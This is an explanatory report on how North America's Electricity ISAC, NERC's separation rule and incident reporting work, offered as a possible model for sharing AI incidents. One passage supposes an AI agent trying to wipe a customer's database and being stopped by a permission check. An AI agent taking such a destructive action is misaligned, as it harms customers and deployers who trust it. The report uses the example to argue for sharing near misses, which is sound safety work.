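# The Electricity ISAC and GridEx as models for AI incident sharing and drills

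## The grid, its reliability body and the Electricity ISAC

The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) helps North American electricity companies warn one another about cyber and physical threats. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) set it up in 1999 and still runs it. NERC also writes the reliability rules for the continent's high-voltage grid and penalizes companies that break them, so a utility that reports a break-in to the E-ISAC is reporting to part of the organization that can penalize it. To encourage reporting, a policy and a code of conduct bar E-ISAC staff from giving NERC's compliance staff information about possible violations, and bar compliance staff from asking them for it.

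Every two years the E-ISAC also runs GridEx, an exercise in which utilities and government agencies across North America respond to the same simulated attack on the grid. Participants in the latest exercise, GridEx VIII in November 2025, told the trade publication RTO Insider (2026) that a shutdown of the US federal government had not disrupted it.

Like electricity companies, companies that build or use artificial intelligence depend on common suppliers and learn things from their own failures that would help others. Whether they could borrow the electricity industry's arrangements depends on what makes those arrangements work and which of the underlying conditions AI companies share. Understanding both requires some knowledge of the grid.

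### Why one utility's trouble spreads

A power grid stores very little electricity, so generators must match customers' demand second by second. North America has four large networks, or interconnections: the Eastern, the Western, Texas and Québec. The big generators within each one turn in step, and when a large plant goes offline, the frequency falls across the whole interconnection within seconds. Power also flows over every path between generator and customer, regardless of the owners' contracts. If one line fails, its load shifts at once to parallel lines, which may belong to another company in another state. If one of those overloads, automatic relays disconnect it to protect the equipment and the load shifts again, a process engineers call a cascade.

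The blackout of August 14, 2003 began in northern Ohio, where three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the local utility had let grow too tall. A software fault had silenced the alarms in the utility's control room, so its operators did not see the trouble building. Then a fourth line overloaded, and within minutes the failure cascaded through parts of eight states and Ontario, cutting off power to about 50 million people, most of whom were not the utility's customers. It also tripped nine US nuclear reactors offline. *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) mentions those shutdowns in explaining why the country's electricity and nuclear regulators now hold joint meetings.

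Operators guard against cascades with a rule of thumb called N-1, which is to run the grid so that losing any single line or generator leaves everything else within its limits. The rule works well for independent faults, which seldom happen at the same time, but much less well for common-mode failures, in which many parts fail from one cause.

Cold is the familiar example, because one weather system can stop generators in a dozen states on the same night. After Winter Storms Fern and Gianna in early 2026, a joint federal and industry review found no significant disruptions to electricity or gas. But generator outages were about as large as those in the arctic weather of January 2025, and NERC's president, Jim Robb, said the combined strains had "brought the system close to the edge" (T&D World, *FERC, NERC Review Finds Bulk-Power System Improvements During Winter 2026*, 2026).

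An attacker can deliberately cause a common-mode failure. Many utilities buy the same control equipment and network software, so a weakness in one product exposes every utility that uses it. In the months before February 2026, RTO Insider reported that a major supplier of enterprise software had disclosed a long-running breach of its product security by a state-backed intruder. An intruder with that kind of access could in principle reach many of the supplier's customers in one week, and N-1 planning does not protect against that.

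In a cascade, neighboring control rooms need live readings and a phone call, and grid operators have their own channels for both. When failures share a common cause, operators instead need to learn from whoever encountered it first which product was affected, what the weakness was, and what the intrusion looked like in the logs. The E-ISAC passes on this information.

### Who runs the grid and who polices it

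Roughly three thousand utilities serve the United States, including investor-owned companies, cooperatives, and utilities owned by cities or other public bodies. Many run only the local wires that reach homes and shops. The reliability system covers the bulk power system, meaning the large generators and the high-voltage lines that carry electricity between regions.

NERC is a not-for-profit corporation that covers the continental United States, Canada and the northern part of the Mexican state of Baja California. The industry founded it in 1968 as a voluntary council, after an earlier major blackout in the Northeast. It now works through six Regional Entities, each covering part of the continent: the Midwest Reliability Organization, the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, ReliabilityFirst, SERC Reliability Corporation, Texas Reliability Entity and the Western Electricity Coordinating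 Council (WECC). They handle much of the direct contact with the industry. For example, ReliabilityFirst's *2027 Business Plan and Budget* (2026) describes its compliance audits of the users, owners and operators of the bulk power system in its region. The auditors and enforcers at NERC and the Regional Entities are the "compliance staff" of the separation rule.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency, oversees NERC in the United States. It certified NERC for its role and approves or rejects the standards that NERC proposes. NERC may enforce those standards subject to FERC's oversight, and FERC may also enforce them independently, according to a Federal Register notice (2026). FERC also reviews budgets, and on October 30, 2025 it accepted the 2026 business plans and budgets of NERC and all six Regional Entities, according to WECC.

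NERC answers to FERC in the United States, but FERC has no authority in Canada. Provinces regulate electricity there, through bodies such as the Ontario Energy Board and the Alberta Utilities Commission, so NERC answers to several provincial regulators and its standards take effect under provincial law. When NERC's trustees met in Canada in August 2025, Robb told them that the challenges before NERC were "continent-wide, spanning national boundaries", according to the American Public Power Association, the trade body for publicly owned utilities.

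For most of NERC's history, its standards were voluntary. The 2003 blackout persuaded the US Congress to make them enforceable through the Energy Policy Act of 2005. FERC certified NERC the next year, and the first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007. A company that violates one can now face a penalty of more than a million dollars per violation per day. The Critical Infrastructure Protection standards cover cyber and physical security, so they are the ones most likely to be relevant when a utility reports something to the E-ISAC.

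### How the E-ISAC came to sit inside NERC

The idea of an ISAC dates from May 1998, a year before the E-ISAC was created, when President Bill Clinton signed a directive on protecting critical infrastructure such as power, banking, telecommunications and water. Private companies owned most of this infrastructure, and the government could not directly see attacks on their systems or defend those systems itself. The directive therefore encouraged each sector to create a center where owners and operators could exchange threat information and good practice. Finance, health care, water and other sectors have since created their own centers.

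In electricity the job fell to NERC, which already brought the utilities together to coordinate their work on reliability. When the sharing center started in 1999, NERC was a voluntary organization with no power to punish anybody. It gained its enforcement role through the 2005 law, which left the center inside a regulator. This combination resulted from the order of events, and it isn't obvious that anyone designing the system from scratch would have chosen it. That matters to anyone thinking of copying it, since some of the utilities' trust in the E-ISAC may date from before NERC could punish them.

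NERC's combination of information sharing and regulation shows in who attends its board meetings. NERC's *Open Board of Trustees Mid Year Meeting Materials* (2026) list both Michael Ball, chief executive of the E-ISAC, and Howard Gugel, NERC's senior vice president for regulatory oversight, among the staff present at the April 16, 2026 meeting. The E-ISAC has its own chief executive and vice president for security operations and intelligence, but no separate board of trustees. NERC describes the center as "organizationally isolated" from its enforcement processes.

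The Electricity ISAC's members are the companies that own and operate electricity assets. Government agencies and organizations in other sectors can join as partners, and the center works closely with the US Departments of Energy and Homeland Security and with the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which utility executives deal with the government. Members get bulletins, webinars, workshops, a place in GridEx and access to a secure online portal where companies and analysts post to one another. The center also runs a program with the Department of Energy and one of its laboratories to share information on cyber risks.

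Membership in the E-ISAC is free, unlike in some other ISACs. It is funded by assessments that NERC levies on the industry, roughly in proportion to the electricity each area consumes, and utilities pass the charge on to their customers. Because no utility can save money by leaving, there is little temptation to let others pay. A small rural cooperative has the same right to the E-ISAC's warnings as a company that serves millions.

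In July 2026, however, three associations of public utilities, whose members help pay for NERC, objected to its draft plan in the American Public Power Association's *Comments on 2027 Business Plan and Budget* (2026). NERC proposes to raise its assessments by 10.3 percent a year from 2027 to 2029. They would reach $153 million in 2029, up from $78 million in 2022. The plan implies a 2026 figure of about $114 million. The assessments fund all of NERC, including standards, enforcement and the E-ISAC.

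The associations say they do not oppose more spending where reliability and security need it, but they want growth below 10 percent and measurable results. They also say NERC may be duplicating federal agencies' work in cybersecurity, including threat intelligence. That criticism bears closely on the E-ISAC. Because the service is free and its funding is compulsory, it has no dues-paying members whose renewals could show its worth, so its value has to be shown in other ways.

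Even at the 2029 figure, all of NERC would cost about 40 cents a year per resident of the United States and Canada. A young industry with a few dozen large companies could not divide a similar cost among so many people.

### Incidents, near misses and the AI terms

For a sharing center, an incident is a failure or attack that causes harm or breaches a system. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The 2026 winter storms were a near miss for the grid as a whole, although some generators had incidents. Incident intelligence is the information about either that helps others detect, prevent or limit the same kind of event, and the victim's name is often the least useful part of it.

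The distinction between an incident and a near miss has practical consequences when it is written into a reporting rule, as NERC found. It described its experience in *Joint Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which it and the Regional Entities sent to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in 2022. The security standards at first required utilities to report only cyber incidents that had affected operations. There were very few over the years, which was good news about the grid, but the rule also allowed a serious intrusion to go unreported as long as the power stayed on.

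FERC therefore ordered NERC to extend the reporting duty to "attempts to compromise" the relevant systems, and the wider rule took effect in January 2021. The E-ISAC received two reports under it that year, both about attempts that had not affected operations.

Two attempts in a year is hardly a believable count for the North American grid, and NERC did not accept it. The count excludes reports that utilities volunteer outside the rule. NERC and the Regional Entities studied 25 companies to find out why it was so low. The standard had let each company write its own criteria for an attempt, on the theory that what looks suspicious differs from one control room to the next. The criteria turned out to be subjective, and most companies' procedures gave staff some further discretion.

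NERC then began drafting a minimum threshold that would exclude phishing emails and routine firewall scans. It told the federal agency, which was writing its own reporting rules, about the same difficulty. A broad definition of an incident brings in too many trivial reports, a narrow one misses early signs, and a vague one produces reports that nobody can compare. Any industry that wants to collect near misses will have to decide what counts as reportable.

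In the AI industry, an AI developer trains a model, and an AI deployer puts a model to use in a product or an organization. For example, a bank is a deployer when it answers customers' questions with a model that it rents from a developer. One company can be both developer and deployer. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions with tools, such as running code or using websites.

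If a deployer's agent tries to wipe a customer's database, the event is an incident if the command succeeds and a near miss if a permission check stops it. For a near miss, it is worth sharing what the agent was asked to do, which model and tools it was using, and why the check held. Thousands of other deployers may be using the same model at the time. A flaw in it would cause a common-mode failure among them, much as a flaw in shared control software would among utilities, and the first deployer to notice might not know who the others were.

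## How threat information moves through the E-ISAC

Threat-information sharing is the exchange of information about incidents among organizations that face the same attackers. Much of this information consists of indicators, the traces an intruder leaves, such as a network address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. The rest describes the intruder's methods, such as guessing passwords on a remote-access gateway and then creating a new administrator account. Software can search a network for indicators, but an attacker can switch to a new address in minutes. Methods change more slowly, but looking for them usually takes a trained person.

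A company that suffers an attack may also have to report it to a regulator or disclose it to the public, but these serve other purposes. A regulator receives a fixed set of facts by a deadline and may use them to judge the company. Public disclosure also reaches the attacker. A utility listed on a US stock exchange must tell investors about a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the notice need not contain anything that would help another utility search its own network. A sharing center needs the technical details early, when the company may still be unsure what has happened.

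### What members send

The E-ISAC's 2026 brochure, *Information Sharing Guide*, lists what the center wants its members to share. Physical items include drones near facilities, people photographing a site, actual and attempted break-ins, arson, cut wires, gunfire damage, and threats against staff. Cyber items include malicious code, phishing, unexplained login attempts, and suspicious traffic from a partner's network. The list also includes control-system anomalies that coincide with a physical event. A cut fence may be the work of a copper thief, and a lost substation reading may be due to a bad cable, but the two together at one site deserve more attention.

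The E-ISAC wants to hear about anything that looks suspicious or out of the ordinary. Members who are unsure can ask its watch desk, which is staffed day and night. The E-ISAC recommends calling about an attack in progress and using email or the members' portal for routine incidents and questions.

Members with a lot of data can use automated channels. Some also send the E-ISAC a spreadsheet of their physical security incidents every week or month. In return, they get an analysis comparing their incidents with those of other participants, so a utility can see whether a rise in thefts is a local problem.

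### One report, from the first call to the bulletin

The following case is invented, but its steps follow the E-ISAC's published descriptions of its work. A small, town-owned electricity utility has one employee who looks after its computers. One night, a substation controller that opens and closes circuit breakers on command freezes, restarts and freezes again. There is no storm, and nobody is working on the controller. The most likely cause is a failing power supply. But the E-ISAC's *Guide for Information Sharing* (2019) lists unexplained freezes, reboots and failures of operational devices first among the cyber events to share.

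The employee phones the watch desk. Staff ask when the trouble happened, which equipment it affected, how an intruder might have got in, and whether the utility has called law enforcement. The employee can answer only half of these questions. The E-ISAC advises utilities to immediately share what they know and add the rest later, because an early report helps the center see whether a pattern is forming.

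An analyst then tries to work out whether this is a fault or an attack, and whether anyone else has the same problem. If the employee finds a strange file on the laptop used to maintain the controller, the E-ISAC can run it on an isolated system to see what it does. According to a 2018 account in the trade publication HSToday, the center also draws on the national laboratories for harder analysis and checks indicators with the ISACs of other sectors. Those checks are useful because a water company, for example, may well own the same controller.

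E-ISAC analysts also use a service called VISOR to find equipment that strangers can reach over the internet or that runs outdated software. VISOR uses public search engines that catalog internet-connected devices. In the invented case, analysts might find that the town's controller accepts connections from anywhere, and that a dozen other utilities have the same setup. If the fault lies in the product, the manufacturer has to be involved. Twenty-two manufacturers and security firms belonged to the E-ISAC's vendor program in December 2025, according to *Testimony of Michael Ball* (2025), which the center's chief executive gave to a US House subcommittee.

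Before sending the warning to other members, the analyst removes the utility's name and other identifying details, unless the utility explicitly agrees to disclosure. Members who post directly to the portal can also leave their names off. Deciding which details to remove takes some judgment. Other utilities need the controller's make, software version and symptoms, but not the name of the town or the maintenance contractor. If only two utilities in a region use that controller, though, the make alone could identify the town.

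The analyst also decides how widely the warning may be shared and marks it according to the Traffic Light Protocol, an international convention maintained by FIRST, an association of incident response teams. The current version, from 2022, has five markings.

| Marking | Who may see the information | Possible use in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it directly | The phone call in which the employee describes the utility's network |
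| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know | A weakness in the controller that the manufacturer has not yet fixed |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organization who need to know | Indicators that a utility may have to pass on to customers it protects |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | A general description of the intruder's method |
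| CLEAR | Anyone | Advice on securing remote access, once a fix is out |

Other ISACs use the same markings. In March 2026 WaterISAC, the water sector's center, reserved an AMBER cyber briefing for members and listed its weekly roundup of software vulnerabilities as CLEAR. The protocol has no legal force and does not encrypt anything, so it depends on recipients respecting it. A narrow marking protects the source and may keep the attacker from learning that someone has noticed, but it also keeps the warning from some people who could use it.

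If a single controller is behaving strangely, the E-ISAC might post a short bulletin on its portal to ask whether other members have seen the same thing. When the evidence is stronger, it can use a faster channel, either issuing what it calls an All-Points Bulletin or holding a conference call for the whole industry, often within hours of a major event. It also sends indicators and bulletins as an automated feed in a standard format that members' security software can read.

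The most formal channel is a NERC Alert. Recent alerts have covered the SolarWinds compromise, in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software, and Log4j, a flaw in a common software component. Depending on the level of the alert, NERC can require companies to report their progress in protecting themselves. These reports also provide information beyond the companies' progress. For example, NERC (2026) cites replies to a September 2025 alert about large electricity users as evidence that demand from data centers and similar loads could increase exponentially within four years.

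A utility that receives the bulletin checks whether it owns the same controller and which software version it runs. It searches its logs for the indicators, blocks the suspicious addresses, and closes the remote connection if operations don't depend on it. At a large company, the automated feed may start some of this before anybody reads the bulletin. At a utility with one computer specialist, that person may not read the bulletin until Monday.

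The replies matter as much as the warning. If three other utilities write that their controllers froze on the same night, the problem extends beyond the town. The cause could be an attack or a faulty update from the manufacturer, and members would want to know about either.

The E-ISAC also shares some of what it learns with government agencies, including the FBI and the Department of Defense, but it does not disclose a member's identity or confidential information without that member's consent. The Department of Energy is piloting an Energy Threat Analysis Center, where industry staff discuss threats with officials, sometimes in classified meetings, and help intelligence analysts understand how those threats would affect a utility. The E-ISAC also has an agreement with the ISAC for state and local governments to share information and analyze common threats, as described in Daily Energy Insider's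 *Information sharing and analysis centers launch partnership to improve grid security*.

### Reports that the rules require

A utility that calls the E-ISAC must still file any report required by law. The E-ISAC receives both voluntary reports and the mandatory cyber reports. NERC's incident-reporting standard, CIP-008, requires companies to notify the E-ISAC of incidents that compromise or disrupt the systems the standard protects, and of attempts to compromise them. Companies under US jurisdiction must also notify a federal cybersecurity center, according to the text of the requirement in myctrl.tools' *CIP-008-6 R4*.

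When FERC ordered the wider reporting rule in 2018, it decided that reports should continue to go to the E-ISAC instead of to FERC itself, with a copy to the Department of Homeland Security, according to NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-008-6* (2018). NERC sends FERC an annual summary.

A company must report an actual incident within one hour and an attempt by the end of the next calendar day, and it must send new information within seven days, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Incident Response and Incident Management* (2020). The clock starts when the company determines that the event qualifies, so a company that takes a week to decide can still report on time. The report must cover the effect on operations, the route of attack, and how far the intruder got or tried to get. A voluntary report can contain much more, such as copies of malicious files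 or a theory that may prove wrong.

In the invented case, the town's utility would probably not have to report under CIP-008, because it runs only local wires and the standard covers the bulk power system. Even on the bulk power system, the duty to report attempted compromises applies only to the more important control systems. An early sign of trouble can therefore fall outside the mandatory rule, and the E-ISAC would hear about it only if someone chose to call.

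These details come from version 6 of the standard. A 2026 federal paperwork notice, *Information Collection Request*, lists a successor, CIP-008-7.1, among revisions that adapt the security standards to virtual machines.

Companies also report electricity emergencies of every cause, including storms, fuel shortages and attacks, to the Department of Energy on its form OE-417. They must report the most serious events, such as a cyberattack that interrupts operations, within an hour, and have six hours or longer for others. The department uses the reports to follow emergencies and publishes a summary of the events. Another NERC standard, EOP-004, covers physical damage, threats and large outages, and companies may submit OE-417 instead of the standard's own form.

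### Automated monitoring

Voluntary and mandatory reports both depend on someone noticing a problem, but the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) does not. Participating companies install a device that collects data about traffic on their business networks. Analysts at the E-ISAC and a Department of Energy laboratory study the data from all participants together and can compare it with intelligence that only the government holds. They send the companies warnings, some of which are classified. The companies keep ownership of their data.

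CRISP charges a fee, unlike ordinary E-ISAC membership. Since 2018, the Department of Energy has supported participation by smaller utilities, mostly cooperatives and municipal companies, recently with about $3 million a year. Utilities in CRISP serve more than 90 percent of US electricity customers, according to Ball, up from 75 percent in 2018. Other members get part of the benefit because the E-ISAC posts anonymized findings on the portal.

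CRISP monitors business networks, while the town's controller in the invented case belongs to the operational network that runs the equipment. CRISP might catch an intruder who came in through an office computer, but it would not detect a controller freezing in a substation, so the E-ISAC still depends on a phone call to learn about a failure like that.

### How many members take part

According to Ball, the E-ISAC had more than 1,900 member and partner organizations in December 2025, and its members served more than 85 percent of the electricity meters in North America. The share of meters is more informative than the number of organizations, which includes government agencies and other partners that are not utilities. But the share of meters doesn't show how many utilities are outside the E-ISAC. Even if all 1,900 organizations were American utilities, more than a thousand of the country's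 utilities would be outside, and most of those are probably small.

Figures exist mainly for mandatory reports, and the numbers are very small. RTO Insider reported that the E-ISAC received three reports under CIP-008 in 2024, all about attempts, and one in 2025, the fewest for any year on record. NERC had already found the 2021 total of two hard to believe.

*Four Years In*, a commentary on the 2024 figures, says such reports can capture subtle signs like repeated failed logins, unusual network scans, and sudden increases in locked accounts. Utilities surely see these signs more often than the three incidents reported for 2024 would suggest. NERC said those incidents showed that attackers were becoming more capable, but three cases are weak evidence of a trend.

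The number of voluntary reports the E-ISAC receives and the share of its members that send them would be better measures of sharing, but neither the 2026 guide nor Ball's testimony gives those figures. The ISAC for retail and hospitality companies (RH-ISAC) does publish them. In 2025, 59 percent of its members shared intelligence, and they made nearly 20,000 contributions, according to its *Year in Review 2025*. That result may not carry over to electricity, since retailers face constant fraud and can share many routine indicators. But it shows that a center can count contributors without revealing who they are.

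### Whether warnings change what utilities do

The best-documented early warning concerns Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group active since mid-2021. It broke into home and small-office routers and used them to reach American infrastructure. Once inside, it mainly used the victims' own administrative tools, which makes an intruder hard to tell from an employee. It apparently aimed to keep its access in case it later wanted to cause disruption, and it did not rush to steal data.

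Microsoft and the US government publicly exposed the group in May 2023. According to Ball, CRISP had begun reporting on it to the Department of Energy and participating companies seven months earlier, in October 2022. He told Congress that such early reporting had allowed the industry to take "proactive mitigations".

That is a substantial head start, if the date is right, but the claim comes from the E-ISAC itself. Ball did not name a utility that acted on the warning, describe what it changed, or say when companies outside CRISP heard about the group. He made the claim while asking Congress to keep funding the program for smaller utilities. The case is also better evidence for monitoring than for voluntary reporting. An intruder who uses ordinary tools gives a utility's staff little to notice, and Ball said the pooled network data revealed the activity.

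In another example, information moved in both directions. North Korea has placed thousands of technology workers in remote jobs abroad under false identities, often using deepfakes, and many of the jobs give them extensive access to company systems. The E-ISAC circulated aliases and network indicators associated with these workers, and members reported receiving applications from the same personas. Ball did not say whether the warnings led any company to reject an applicant.

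The 2026 guide also quotes an anonymous security specialist at a participating company, who credits the center's analysis of physical incidents with significantly reducing them. The quotation includes no figures and appears in a brochure that encourages members to share information.

Ball told Congress that no cyberattack had cut off power to customers in North America. This is hard to credit to the E-ISAC, because power companies must also follow mandatory security standards and some capable intruders may have chosen to wait. A more direct test of the E-ISAC's effect would be to count how many recipients of a bulletin found its indicators on their own networks or changed a setting because of it. Neither the guide nor Ball's testimony includes such a count.

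## The separation from compliance staff and the case for candor

An honest account of how an intruder got into a utility's network may also show that the utility violated a security standard. NERC's separation rule is an attempt to let the utility give the E-ISAC that account without also giving it to the people who bring penalty cases.

### What the rule forbids

NERC's trustees adopted the underlying policy on March 8, 2013, nearly six years after the first mandatory standards took effect. NERC's *Board of Trustees Agenda* (2012) had listed a policy statement on the center for approval a year earlier. The policy bars E-ISAC staff from telling compliance staff about possible violations, and it bars compliance staff from seeking that information. Both prohibitions also cover indirect routes, so an analyst cannot pass a tip through a colleague in another department.

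NERC's *Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center Code of Conduct*, adopted in May 2014 and revised in 2015 and 2020, sets the rules for carrying out the policy. Its central term, Protected Information, means whatever a company volunteers to the center and does not report to any other part of NERC. E-ISAC staff must keep this information from the rest of NERC, even if it concerns a violation, unless an exception applies.

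The exceptions allow a report that still identifies the company or the location of its equipment to go to NERC's chief executive, the general counsel for legal advice, anyone the company has approved, and people authorized under policies of the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council. NERC may also disclose such a report where the law requires it. Once the center has removed the identifying details, it may share the report with the NERC department that monitors grid conditions and issues NERC Alerts. That department has no compliance duties.

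E-ISAC staff also have no compliance duties, so no one handles a utility's reports while also auditing it. But the code sets no waiting period for an analyst who moves to a compliance job. The analyst would still have to keep old reports confidential, but would be unlikely to forget them.

The code also keeps the two groups physically apart. Staff need a keycard to enter the E-ISAC's operations room, and only they know the combination of the safe that holds the keys to its document cabinets. Only E-ISAC staff and designated technicians have unrestricted access to the portal. A NERC spokesperson has described a firewall between the E-ISAC's network and the rest of NERC's.

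NERC's general counsel interprets the code and investigates alleged breaches. Employees who break it must notify the general counsel immediately, and NERC can dismiss anyone who willfully breaks it or knowingly fails to report a breach. All NERC employees take training on the code every year and certify in writing that they understand it. The E-ISAC logs every identifiable report that leaves the center. The code assigns oversight of the arrangement to five senior NERC officials, including the chief executive and the head of the E-ISAC, and to nobody from the industry.

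A utility's lawyer might notice two gaps in the code. First, it provides for disciplining an employee who leaks, but it does not require compliance staff to drop a case that began with a leak. Second, its prohibitions cover compliance staff at the Regional Entities, but its training and disciplinary provisions mention only NERC employees. The Regional Entities may have their own sanctions, but the code does not require any.

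### When a report reveals a violation

Suppose a company that runs high-voltage lines finds that an intruder logged in to its control-center network through the account of a contractor who left five months ago. NERC's security standards require a company to end a departing worker's remote access within 24 hours, so the company has discovered both an attack and its own violation.

The company calls the E-ISAC and mentions the contractor's account, because other utilities need to know how the intruder got in. E-ISAC staff can then warn members, without naming the company, to look for old accounts, but they cannot tell the auditors what the company reported.

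But this intrusion also falls under CIP-008, the incident-reporting standard, and the mandatory report must describe the route of attack. The code excludes mandatory reports from Protected Information. The 2013 policy still seems to cover them, since it applies to any possible violation that E-ISAC staff learn of in their work. If so, the E-ISAC could not forward the report to compliance staff but could give it to the staff who develop NERC's standards. The company must also send the report to a federal cybersecurity center.

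The code fully protects anything the company adds voluntarily, such as logs or a guess about the intruder's identity, as long as it goes only to the E-ISAC. Information that a company reports to the government loses that protection. Read literally, this rule covers evidence handed to the FBI, even though E-ISAC staff ask callers whether they have contacted law enforcement.

The call also leaves the company's duties to compliance staff unchanged. NERC encourages companies to report their own violations at any time and periodically requires them to certify that they comply with particular standards. This company could not honestly certify that it had removed the contractor's access on time. When NERC sets a penalty, it counts in the company's favor that the company reported the violation to compliance staff itself, and it counts concealment against the company. The company gets no such credit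 for telling the E-ISAC, because the separation rule keeps compliance staff from learning about the call.

Compliance staff may also find the old account on their own. At the next audit they can ask when each departed worker's access ended and request evidence that the company filed its CIP-008 reports. The policy restricts what they may get from the E-ISAC, but they can still put these questions to the company. The code does not protect information that turns up through compliance monitoring. The company is therefore assured that its call to the E-ISAC will not start a case, but it has no immunity.

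The possible penalty is large because the daily maximum can apply from the date the standard took effect, according to the Utilities Technology Council (2021), a trade association. Five months at $1 million a day comes to about $150 million. Actual penalties are far smaller. In 2019 NERC imposed what was then its largest penalty for security violations, $10 million for 127 violations at one company, or about $79,000 each. It closes many minor cases with no fine. But a lawyer advising the company in the first hour doesn't know whether the case will end in a large fine, a small one or none.

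### Whether the rule produces candor

The argument for the separation rule is that utilities hold back reports because they fear penalties, and that the rule removes enough of that fear for them to report. The argument also assumes that NERC could not get the same information any other way, and that the information does more for the grid than the penalty cases NERC gives up for it. The rule is worth having only if all four claims are at least roughly true.

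NERC's *Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2021) gave fear of penalties as the reason for the code. The best outside evidence for that fear comes from CSC 2.0, a voluntary effort that continued the work of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which the US Congress created in 2019 to develop a national approach to cybersecurity and which ended in 2021. CSC 2.0's *Revising Public-Private Collaboration to Protect U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2023) said that in-house lawyers "on occasion" advised electricity companies not to share certain information with the E-ISAC for liability reasons, which could include enforcement, as Utility Dive reported. Ron Fabela, chief technology officer of the security firm Xona Systems, told the publication that the E-ISAC's place inside NERC was a common worry and often got in the way of open sharing.

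Lawyers' advice is direct evidence of the deterrent, but nobody has counted the reports that companies withheld, and "on occasion" is a much weaker claim than "often". A company that admits a lapse may also worry about lawsuits and state regulators, not only NERC. Fear of NERC might explain why a company keeps quiet about an old account, but it hardly explains silence about most items on the E-ISAC's list of things to share, such as drones, cut fences and phishing emails, because they reveal no violation.

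Small utilities that run only local wires could provide a test of whether fear of penalties discourages reporting. They can join the E-ISAC, but most have little or nothing to fear from NERC's security standards. If they reported break-ins to their networks much more readily than similar-sized companies that NERC regulates, that would suggest the fear matters. This comparison would require the missing figures on voluntary reports, broken down by type of member.

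Even if the fear is real, the separation policy may not remove much of it. CSC 2.0 described lawyers' reluctance ten years after NERC's trustees adopted the policy. The security consultant Tom Alrich, who thinks the concern is overblown, told Utility Dive that NERC had built a physical wall through its Washington office to separate the E-ISAC from compliance staff, but that the lawyers did not seem reassured.

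NERC's spokesperson answered the criticism by citing the code of conduct, the separate staff and the network firewall, and said the process had "worked effectively and without fail". NERC would know about breaches that its general counsel had investigated, but a utility has no easy way to check. If auditors arrived a few months after a utility called the E-ISAC, it could not tell whether a leak had prompted the audit. An outside review of the E-ISAC's log of identifiable reports, with published results, would be better evidence than the spokesperson's assurance.

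The E-ISAC does not promise members immunity. In its 2026 guide, it responds to the question of whether sharing information will trigger enforcement action by stating that it maintains separation from enforcement and conducts no compliance reviews. It doesn't give a plain "no", which would be misleading because a company could still face a penalty for the same facts if auditors found them another way.

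The claim that NERC could not get the information otherwise is true of only some information. The network-monitoring program CRISP collects data without anyone admitting a mistake, and equipment manufacturers and government agencies supply other information. Compulsory reporting has been a poor substitute for candor so far, though a clearer definition of an attempted compromise might improve it. Candor matters most for learning about the mistakes that let an intruder in and about events inside control rooms and substations, which CRISP does not monitor.

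The value of these reports is also uncertain. Miller (2020), who had worked at the E-ISAC, told FERC that shared information was "voluminous but often inconsequential", and that organizations often shared it to gain political points. He was describing the whole security community, including government, and the E-ISAC's better reports may well be an exception. Still, a rule that produced more reports of the kind he described would add little value.

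Withholding a report from compliance staff deprives them of information only if the company would have reported the problem without that protection. Confidentiality also has a drawback that doesn't depend on penalties. An E-ISAC analyst who learns that a company is leaving its control center exposed can urge it to fix the problem and can warn other members, but cannot tell the people who could require the fix. Because the grid is interconnected, the company's neighbors share the risk. This seems acceptable if companies usually fix what they report. A company that calls for help probably intends to, but nobody has published evidence on how often companies do.

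### Why the E-ISAC stays inside NERC

CSC 2.0 did not recommend moving the E-ISAC out of NERC, the most direct remedy for the lawyers' worry, because the center would probably lose key funding and relationships. CSC 2.0 called the problem "an obstacle without an obvious solution" and also rated energy as one of the strongest sectors for cooperation between government and companies.

The funding would be hard to replace. The E-ISAC accounted for 37.9 percent of NERC's statutory funding in 2021, according to FERC's *Order on Compliance Filings* (2021). At a similar share of NERC's 2026 assessments of about $114 million, an independent center would need more than $40 million a year. It would have to charge dues, which might drive away the small utilities that now join for free, or ask Congress for money or the power to levy the industry itself.

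Fabela suggested the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could run the center. That agency does not enforce the grid standards, so a utility would have less reason to think a call might lead to a violation finding. But he cautioned that federal agencies tend to lag behind the private sector in putting security policy into practice. Moving the E-ISAC into a US agency would also create a problem for its Canadian members, who now report to a not-for-profit corporation that serves both countries.

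Utilities have instead gained more influence over the center within NERC. In 2015 the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council reviewed the E-ISAC and set up a Member Executive Committee of eleven people, mostly senior executives at member companies. The committee's work includes helping to develop policies for protecting confidential information, but it can only advise, and NERC's trustees make the decisions. *Compliance Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2020) corrects an earlier document that said the committee had "approved" the E-ISAC's long-term plan, when it had only endorsed it.

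### What the standards writers may see

The lawyers worried that too much information would leave the E-ISAC, while FERC wanted to know whether enough reached the people who write NERC's security standards. The center may see a new method of attack before anyone else in the industry, and the existing standards may not cover it. In January 2020 FERC asked how NERC received information from the E-ISAC and whether that information influenced the standards. It said it was not asking for the reports themselves.

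NERC answered in June that the code also barred the standards staff from seeing volunteered reports, even with the company's name removed. They could see analyses that combined and anonymized several members' information, along with the E-ISAC's public reports and mandatory CIP-008 reports. NERC promised quarterly meetings between the two groups and a "gap analysis", in which experts would look for threats the E-ISAC had learned about that the standards did not address.

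The code is therefore stricter than it would need to be to reassure utilities about penalties, since standards staff cannot fine anyone. NERC says that broad restrictions encourage broad sharing. This is plausible, since a utility might well not want its own break-in to become the reason for a new rule, but the broader restriction also hinders NERC's other work more. Any regulator that also hosted a sharing center, including one for AI, would have to decide how far to extend the restriction.

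FERC accepted the answer in January 2021. It was unsure how much of the gap analysis the code would allow, so it gave NERC 120 days to explain. It also ordered NERC to write into its rules that FERC would receive every All-Points Bulletin by the time the bulletin was released.

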